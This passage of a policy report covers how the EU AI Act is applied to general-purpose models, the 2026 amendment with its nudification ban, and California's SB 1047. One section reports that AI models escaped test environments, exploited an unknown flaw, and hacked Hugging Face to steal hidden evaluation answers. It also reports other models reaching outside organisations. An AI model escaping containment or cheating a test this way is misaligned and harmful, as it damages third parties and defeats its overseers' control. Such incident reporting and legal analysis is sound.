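As Cornelia Kutterer had hoped, the list settles much of the dispute over the words "specific to" in the definition of systemic risk, at least for the four risks on it. Discrimination is not on the list, so if OpenAI's model rates job applicants lower because of their language, the code commits OpenAI to consider whether this is a systemic risk to fundamental rights, but not to test for it.

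Parliament wanted compulsory external testing in 2023 but did not get it. Eighteen months later, the experts put a qualified version into the code of practice, after a much longer public discussion than the negotiators had held.

About two dozen companies had signed the code of practice by 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No large Chinese developer was on the first list. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had argued in 2023 against regulating models at all, and had joined dozens of other European business leaders in early July 2025 in asking for a two-year pause of the Act's main duties.

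Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His complaint was justified on outside testers, because the legislators had considered requiring them and dropped the requirement. But the code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show compliance in other ways. Refusing mainly means that the company has to explain its own methods to the AI Office, which can ask it more questions.

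### What counts as a model, a provider and a modification

The Commission published guidelines on these terms on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. They are not binding, since only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it.

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, which is difficult to measure. The guidelines instead use an indicative test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would reach 10²³ FLOP in about seven hours. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

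The provider is normally the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU but another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company becomes the model's provider. Without this rule, a developer outside Europe could publish a model with an "EU excluded" notice, and nobody would be responsible for it.

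Under the rule on modifications, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider, with a provider's responsibilities, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose the software company in the recruitment example trains GPT-4 further on its own data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, so the threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 100 chips, the software company would need more than five years to reach that threshold, so in practice it will never become the model's provider.

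The one-third threshold protects small companies, which was one of Kai Zenner's main concerns in 2023. But as Google pointed out that year, computation does not measure risk. Researchers have shown that anyone with the weights of an open model can remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars. That might be the most dangerous modification possible, and it uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute.

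The guidelines also leave the line between a model and a system unclear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 37 academic papers selected from 896. They found that definitions are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly on this distinction. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system and 43 of an AI model, and many of the model definitions only call a model a part of a system. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. On that definition an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it act, is a system. The distinction matters because systems and models come within the Act's scope in different ways.

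### The compute threshold since 2023

When the deal was reached in December 2023, probably only a handful of models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so these counts rest on outside estimates. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, the threshold the Council had wanted.

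The European Commission seems not to have changed the threshold. When enforcement began, its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed documents for companies to consult, including guidelines, codes and a template for training data summaries, but no delegated act on the threshold.

The fixed threshold has therefore covered more models each year, as France predicted in January 2024. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. That is closer to the Act's definition, but it would stop covering older models that were still in use and just as risky.

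Leaving the number unchanged is defensible for now, since a developer that has written one safety framework can reuse most of it for its next model. But it relies more on the AI Office's capacity to read what developers send. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computation a developer used and what its evaluations found.

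### The AI Office and the Scientific Panel

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, took the figures from a reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to a member of Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Most of the safety unit has a technical background. By August the Commission was recruiting more people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

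If the safety unit stayed the same size, each member would have between two and a half and eight models to follow by the end of 2028 under Kumar and Manning's forecast. This measure is crude because a few developers make most of the models, but it shows why the letter expresses concern about verification.

Enforcement was weakest in the first year. From August 2025 developers had duties, but the AI Office could not yet punish them or compel them to hand over information. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on "qualified alerts", formal warnings about a risky model from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that the Act created. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent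 expert support*, 2026), so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months of that year.

This fits the expectation that added duties arrive without the means to carry them out. The cause was slow recruitment, not the text of the chapter, though a provision that nobody had costed in advance gave the Commission little reason to start early. The panel now has 60 members, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists specialists in model evaluation, cyber offence and compute measurement among them.

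The AI Office's full powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Anyone working with a developer can report suspected violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. The 2026 amendment extended the office's remit to systems that a developer builds on its own model.

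Virkkunen's staff used the powers almost at once. In August the Commission demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By then several incidents had raised the question whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

### What the research exclusion covers

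Three clauses of the Act exclude research, and they do so in different ways.

- **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development *activity* on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded.
- **Article 3(63)** leaves *models* out of the definition of a general-purpose model while developers use them for research, development or prototyping before release.
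- **Article 2(6)** excludes systems and models that someone has developed and put into service for the *sole purpose* of scientific research and development.

Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and according to a recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the damage they could do.

For most products, it makes sense for regulation to start at the point of sale. A toy maker's prototype can hardly hurt anyone outside the workshop, and regulating every experiment would slow research for little benefit. Parliament had this kind of testing in mind in June 2023, when its mandate excluded pre-release work on AI *systems*. The negotiators later extended the exclusion to models.

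Some researchers think the Act's exclusions for research are too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) examines the exceptions for scientific and product-oriented research and argues that the Act often does not account for how AI researchers work. University researchers may therefore face unintended duties, while it is disputed whether the largest companies have any duties for their most powerful unreleased models.

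### Models used only inside a company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls this internal deployment and gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. The use that worries people most is AI research, where a company's best model helps to build its successor. The code's safety chapter lists the ability to automate such research as a source of systemic risk, and signatories must describe in their reports how they use models to develop other models. Unlike the AI Act, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, expressly mentions internal use.

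Pistillo tests the arguments on both sides. The case for including internal *systems* is fairly direct. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines as supplying the system to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives staff in its Paris office an internal AI system to work with has arguably put that system into service.

For *models* the argument needs more steps, because the Act covers only providers that place a model on the market:

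1. Placing on the market means making a model available on the EU market for the first time.
2. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.
3. The Commission's general guide to product law understands commercial activity broadly, as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's regulation on deforestation includes use in the trader's own business.
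4. A company that uses its own model in its own business may therefore have placed it on the market.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines support this conclusion, since they list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But the example is limited, because it follows a recital under which the duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

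The fourth step is open to a further objection. The drafters included own use in the definition of putting a *system* into service but left it out of the definitions that apply to models. They would not have needed to include it if any business use already counted as placing on the market. A court could well conclude that own use brings only systems under the Act.

The argument also depends on where a model is used. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States, and Pistillo notes that it remains unclear how courts will interpret the words "in the Union". If only staff in San Francisco use a model, the Act may not apply to it, however "own use" is interpreted.

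Pistillo concludes that the Act could apply to the internal deployment of a system, or of a model built into a system, unless the developer made and used it solely for scientific research. The Act arguably does not cover work done before that deployment. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the clauses, but it leaves open whether a model that writes the code for a company's next commercial product serves "scientific" research at all. The word "sole" suggests that such a model does not qualify, because it also serves the business.

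### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including Sol, its flagship at the time, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's production systems to steal the hidden answers to the evaluation they were taking.

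The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to an unsigned news account, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, the company suspended its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 past test runs. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which models had gained access to outside organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic seems to have missed it for about three months. The code's reporting deadlines can't help while the developer doesn't know about an incident.

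Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face hack. The notification makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the Act's incident rules plainly don't cover its tests. It doesn't prove that the Act applies, since a careful company may notify when it is unsure.

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Also on 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The experts warned of weak safety practices at leading labs and of incidents that may go unreported.

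Virkkunen said that the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more. By Uuk's summary of the press report, it wanted to know:

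- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So far the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

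### Whether the Act covers the escapes

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He thinks that the legislators never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer has put an escaped agent into service.

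An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different view, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone would want a rule here, but it fits the text poorly. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it to someone for commercial use. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Scannell's reading is better on this point, because affecting the market isn't the same as placing a model on it.

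The Commission has a stronger argument, which depends on which model escaped and when. Article 2(8) excludes testing only before release. If a model was already on sale in the EU when its developer ran the test, the exclusion doesn't cover the test, and the developer already had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. But OpenAI sold Sol as its flagship by July, and Anthropic offered Opus 4.7 to the public in the spring, so the exact dates of the tests will be important. A company could reply that it tested a version it never released. But under the guidelines, a developer's later work on a model normally counts as part of the same model.

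The case is harder when the developer released the model only after the incident. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it includes risks from development, and so do the guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted this when they signed the code, which commits signatories to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue development only if they consider the risks acceptable. The remaining difficulty is that the duty has to apply retroactively, because the model was not yet a general-purpose model under the Act's definition when the test took place.

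The exclusion most plausibly applies to Anthropic's internal research model. If Anthropic never placed it on the market and used it only for research, Articles 2(8) and 3(63) both appear to cover it, and the recital about systemic risk can't override them. The final sentence of Article 2(8), on testing in real-world conditions, doesn't change this, even though the model ended up in the real world. Nobody planned these break-ins, and the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

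| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Test of a model already on the EU market | Probably yes; the exclusion covers only work before release |
| Test of a model that the developer released later | Arguable; Article 55 and the code cover development, but the definition leaves the model out until release |
| Test of a model that the developer never released | Probably not, unless its internal use counts as placing on the market |

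The last row shows the most serious gap, because the danger to Hugging Face or anyone else doesn't depend on whether the developer later sells the model. Other laws still apply. For example, a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, though OpenAI calls the case meritless. But these laws apply after the damage is done, whereas the Act's duty to assess risks is meant to prevent it.

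Scannell is only partly right that nobody foresaw the problem. A recital of the Act lists loss of human control among the systemic risks, and the October 2023 note had warned that the most capable models might have abilities nobody understood. But the drafters did not foresee that such a model could do harm while being tested.

The code shows that late, general wording can be useful. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a duty to assess systemic risks without knowing how anyone would do it, which left room for experts to add provisions on loss of control, cyberattacks and reporting deadlines in 2025. A detailed list from 2023 might have needed an amendment by 2026. The research exclusion is just as brief, but a code of practice can't fix it in the same way, because a code can only describe how to fulfil a duty that already applies. Commission guidelines could adopt a wider reading,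 which companies could challenge in court. Only the legislators or the EU's courts can settle where the exclusion ends.

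## 2025 to 2026: the first amendment of the Act and its own late insertions

When the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act on 19 November 2025, most of the Act did not yet apply. The Commission wanted to postpone the Act's core, the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council agreed to the delay. They also banned "nudification" apps and took AI in machinery largely out of the Act, neither of which the Commission had proposed. The amendment therefore shows what happened to the oldest part of the Act, and it has late insertions of its own.

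### A proposal without an impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It gave three reasons in the memorandum attached to its proposal: the amendments were "technical in nature", they were meant to help implement rules that politicians had already agreed, and there were no policy options worth comparing. Instead, a staff working document set out the reasoning, the stakeholders' views and the expected savings, which the Commission estimated at between €297 million and €433 million.

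The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and 106 from a panel of small companies, which is far more feedback than a clause written between two trilogues gets.

The claim that there were no options is hard to accept, because the Commission had to choose one itself. Under its proposal, the high-risk rules would start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and adopted those final deadlines. This gave companies certainty and the longest delay the proposal allowed, but it also delayed protection for the people the rules cover by the same amount. An assessment could have compared a conditional start with fixed dates.

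The working document also had a thin basis in places, because it often relied on the 2021 impact assessment, which did not cover provisions added to the Act later. The proposal changed at least two of those provisions, the literacy duty and the registration of systems that pass through the high-risk filter. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticizes the Commission more broadly for presenting the whole digital package as technical although it contained substantive changes.

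Six days after the proposal, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared other hurried proposals on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. According to *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, the Commission gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. It published the evidence for the farm proposal only after the legislators had approved the law.

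Anjinho mainly objected that the Commission could skip an impact assessment in urgent cases without having defined urgency. In April 2026 the Commission listed some criteria, including "political context". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), which closed the cases on 23 June, calls this too vague.

Her findings don't cover the AI proposal and don't apply to it directly, because the Commission justified the missing assessment by the technical nature of the changes, not by urgency, and attached the working document from the start. But the organisations that went to the Ombudsman also complained that the Commission's "reality checks", meetings about how rules work in practice, usually include only companies. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that 35 organisations and researchers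 said much the same about the AI proposal. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum in which civil society can take part, but the AI Office had not set it up seven months after applications closed.

### The dispute over machinery

According to the European Parliament, it adopted its negotiating mandate on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The first trilogue took place the same day. Technical staff then agreed most of the text in about three weeks, leaving five subjects for the trilogue of 28 April. The talks broke down over one of them, AI inside products.

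The Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. AI in products under Section A, such as toys, lifts, medical devices and machinery, has to meet the Act's requirements as well as the product's own safety law. The Act's requirements apply to products under Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, only once the EU has written them into the law for that sector. Parliament wanted to move all of Section A into Section B.

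The Presidency of the Council of the EU told the ambassadors in its note of 17 April that no government supported this, because it would largely exempt those sectors from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". It instead offered Parliament a package to reduce duplication, and asked the ambassadors how much further they would go. The most far-reaching of its four options was to move a few product laws into Section B, and the example it gave was machinery.

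Much of the pressure came from German politics and industry. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose party belongs to the European People's Party, had called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. The day before the trilogue, his Social Democratic coalition partners wrote to their own members of the European Parliament, urging them to resist. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation" and that Digital Europe, an industry association, put the unnecessary costs at up to €31 billion. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's rapporteurs in 2023, replied that a complete shift would replace one framework with "twelve separate compliance logics".

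The €31 billion is at least seventy times the savings that the Commission expected from its whole proposal. The two figures measure different things, and the association has an interest in a high estimate. Still, legislators were deciding whether to exempt whole industries without an independent estimate of what either choice would cost, which an impact assessment normally provides.

The negotiators gave up at about two in the morning, after twelve hours of talks. They had already agreed on the new dates for the high-risk rules and on the nudification ban, but neither could pass without the rest of the deal. Both sides were under pressure because, without a new law by 2 August, companies would have had to meet requirements for which the standards did not exist.

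The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Only the machinery law moved out of Section A. In exchange, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028, which is why the amendment's title names a third regulation.

The deal also narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether AI in a product is high-risk. The term still covers any component whose failure would endanger people, such as software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger, but it now excludes software that only shortens the wait for a lift. For the other product laws in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can set aside requirements of the Act that a sector's own law already covers.

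Parliament's demand was public before the trilogues, but the version limited to machinery took shape during them, within about three weeks. Under that version, AI in machines will be covered only by the general safety rules for machinery if the Commission is late with the delegated acts. The Commission had already missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on the high-risk filter, so a delay is plausible.

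### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months.

In the recitals of the amending regulation, the legislators cite missing standards as a main cause. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and a harmonised standard would specify how to measure it and document the result. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. Without the standards, each company would have had to work out the requirements alone and hope that the authorities agreed.

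The other official cause was that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating national authorities. There was also a shortage of conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that test certain products and systems before sale.

The effect of industry pressure is harder to measure. EU leaders had been calling for simpler rules since autumn 2024, following a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, and European business leaders had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. But the missing standards would have been a good reason to postpone the rules even without lobbying. Industry pressure probably explains more of the rest of the package, such as the reliefs for mid-sized companies, which the missing standards did not require.

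The postponement will still have an effect after the new dates have passed. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment makes clear that if one unit was sold before that date, every later unit of the same type is treated the same way. The software company in the recruitment example can therefore sell its tool to private employers in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the city, must comply by August 2030. A tool built on someone else's model may not stay unchanged for long, because that model gets replaced, but it will be debatable whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

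### The oldest rules as a comparison

The Commission proposed the high-risk requirements in 2021 with an impact assessment, and Parliament and the Council examined them for more than two years. If lateness were the main cause of implementation gaps, these requirements should have had fewer gaps than the provisions added later.

The high-risk rules did worse on three of the four signs of an implementation gap, because they apply late, they lacked standards and authorities, and legislators rewrote parts of them before anyone had enforced them. The rules on general-purpose models, which took their final form in the last weeks of 2023, started on the planned day, though their code of practice was ten weeks late. In this comparison, the worst gaps were in rules that had been drafted early and formally assessed, not in those settled late.

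Comparing the high-risk rules with the model rules can't separate the effect of being added late from the effect of being easier to administer. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of companies in many sectors and need standards, testing bodies and authorities in 27 countries, while the model rules apply to a few dozen developers and need one office and one code.

The high-risk chapter also contains later additions, namely the filter and the fundamental rights assessment. This weakens the comparison only a little, because the missing standards concern requirements that were in the original proposal, such as risk management, data quality and accuracy.

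The late additions may have slowed the original rules. The standards bodies had to begin before the text was final. The Commission also spent much of 2024 and 2025 on the code and guidelines for models while its guidelines on high-risk systems fell behind. If the same people did both jobs, the newest rules caused some of the delay in the oldest. No document shows this, but if true, it would reverse the lesson of the comparison. A study of the Commission's staffing could settle the question.

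People find out which cases a rule misses by applying it. The most serious gap in the model rules is that it is unclear whether they cover models in testing. This came to light because the rules were in force when AI agents broke out of their test environments. The high-risk rules may have equally serious gaps that will appear only after December 2027.

### The ban on nudification apps

Late in 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) traces the ban to this scandal. The measures listed in the Commission's November proposal did not include a ban.

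Both co-legislators included a ban in their negotiating mandates. The Council did so on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's committees followed five days later by 101 votes to 9, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the amendment, later said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban". The Presidency told the ambassadors in April that the compromise reflected the Council's wording well, though it had an interest in saying so. It is unclear who had the idea first.

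The ban was drafted quickly. A Presidency draft of 12 February doesn't mention it in the recitals where the final act explains it, so the Council probably wrote its version in the four weeks before its mandate. The deal came eight weeks after the mandate.

The new points in Article 5 cover child sexual abuse material. They also cover realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system produces it foreseeably and repeatably, without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

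The recitals list refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways to report abuse as possible safeguards, which should match the state of the art. They exclude cartoons, virtual try-on of clothes and medical images from the ban. They also allow authorised testing of systems for child abuse material. Testers can check for sexual images of adults with people who consent, which is not possible with children.

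| Case | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs | Yes, unless the app reliably obtains the consent of the person shown |
| A general image generator undresses people on request and has no filter | Yes, for the provider |
| A user gets around good filters once | No, if the provider corrects the fault when it learns of it |
| Someone retrains an open model to make fake nudes and publishes it | Yes, for that person; probably not for the original developer, if the retraining counts as a significant modification |
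| A magazine uses a lawful tool to make a fake nude of an actress | Yes, for the magazine |
| A man makes one of a colleague at home, for himself | No, because the Act doesn't cover private use |

The ban's biggest limit is its exemption for private use, since private individuals probably make most of these images. Legislators reasonably focused on providers, because one company can stop millions of misuses, while no authority can inspect millions of phones. A 2024 directive requires member states to punish people who share such images, but they have until June 2027 to pass the laws. Open models are the other weak point, because people can cheaply retrain an image model on a few hundred pictures, and nobody has yet decided whether such a small change is a "significant technical modification".

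The text is careful for a clause written in weeks. It separates providers from deployers, deals with misuse, and has one of the longest explanations in the amendment. Both sides wanted a narrow ban, so the technical staff could spend their time on scope. The provision has been in force for only three days and applies from 2 December 2026. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Whether "reasonable and adequate" works as a test will depend on the first cases.

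### The AI Office's wider remit

Grok would also be a natural first case for the AI Office. Before the amendment, national authorities supervised most AI systems and the office supervised models. It now has exclusive competence over two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same group;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

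Grok belongs to both groups because xAI developed the model and the chatbot is built into the social network X. National authorities continue to supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the justice system, along with systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

This change was in the Commission's proposal. Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in when the office did nothing, but the Council insisted that the office have exclusive competence. Under the compromise, a national authority can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. This check is weak because an authority that disagrees with the answer can't open its own case.

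Who supervises a recruitment tool will depend on who made the underlying model. A software company that builds its tool on GPT-4 answers to a national authority. If OpenAI sold a competing tool built on its own model, it would answer to the AI Office, although both tools would have to meet the same requirements. A city that uses either tool stays under national supervision.

The penalties differ too. For systems under its supervision, the office can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any provision of the Act, including those for which the Act sets no specific fine. On this wording, the office could fine OpenAI for neglecting the AI literacy of the staff who run ChatGPT, while a fine for the same failure at the software company would depend on national law. This difference looks like a side effect of broad wording, and nothing in the recitals suggests that the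 legislators wanted it.

The office also received the power to inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse. The Commission estimated that the new tasks, including a test environment for companies, needed 53 posts, of which it could fill 15 by moving existing staff. Nobody had made such an estimate for the model rules in 2023. The posts are not guaranteed, however, because the amendment only requires "adequate resources" subject to the annual budget.

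### Cosmetic change or rollback

Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the conservative ECR group abstained because the changes did not go far enough, and that the liberal Renew group and two groups further to the right made the same criticism. The Greens and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, though they welcomed the nudification ban.

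The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo is among those who wanted the amendment to go further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because, in her view, the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time. She is largely right about the requirements, since those on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight will be roughly the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026.

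Civil rights and privacy groups criticised the changes from the other side. More than forty organisations wrote to Parliament in April that the changes weakened the protection of fundamental rights, especially for biometric identification and for AI in schools and medicine. The negotiators softened the proposal, so some of what the groups feared did not happen. The Commission had wanted to end registration for providers that use the high-risk filter, which would have made wrong self-assessments very hard to find. The final act keeps registration but requires fewer details. Medical devices also stayed in Section A. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, gives the act a mixed verdict but praises the nudification ban as an answer to a concrete harm.

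The charge that the amendment is a rollback is strongest for the exemption for systems already on the market. The original Act included that exemption, but sixteen more months of sales will extend it to many more systems, some of which will be used to make decisions about jobs and loans for years. The exemption is permanent, so the change is substantive even if it leaves every requirement in place.

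Raposo's point about time is harder to answer. The postponement does not produce the missing standards, and a recital that the Commission "should ensure" support in due time is not binding. If the standards are late again in 2027, the legislators will face the same choice they had in April 2026, with another year's worth of exempted systems on the market.

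## Late changes to frontier AI laws in the United States, 2024 to 2026

American states make laws without trilogues. In California, one chamber passes a bill, the other amends it, and the first votes again on the result. The legislature prints each amended version, and committee staff publish an analysis for the members who vote on it. Even so, legislators rewrote two California bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in their last weeks, and New York rewrote a third after its legislature had passed it. This suggests that closed meetings are not the main cause of late changes. Most of the state changes removed duties, whereas most of the EU's late insertions added them.

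### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and send a yearly certification to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

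The California Senate passed a version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. In June the Assembly's privacy committee added a requirement for audits by accredited outside auditors from 2028 and let the Frontier Model Division update the compute threshold from 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). By then the bill covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

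Developers wanted it cut back. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators abolished the Division, stopped the state from enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred, and gave companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents. Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

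- The Division disappeared, and its main tasks went to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.
- Auditors had to follow binding rules, where the Division would only have given them guidance.

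Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic but not all of them, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) dates the amended version to 19 August, so Anthropic would have first seen the new text in print two days before announcing that it thought the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate passed it on 29 August.

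The August changes included concessions, but they also made the bill stricter. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required yearly audits from 1 January 2026, two years earlier than the June text did. The board that had to approve the state's regulations would not have had members until that same day. Developers could easily have needed auditors before auditing rules existed, much as European companies nearly had to meet high-risk requirements without standards.

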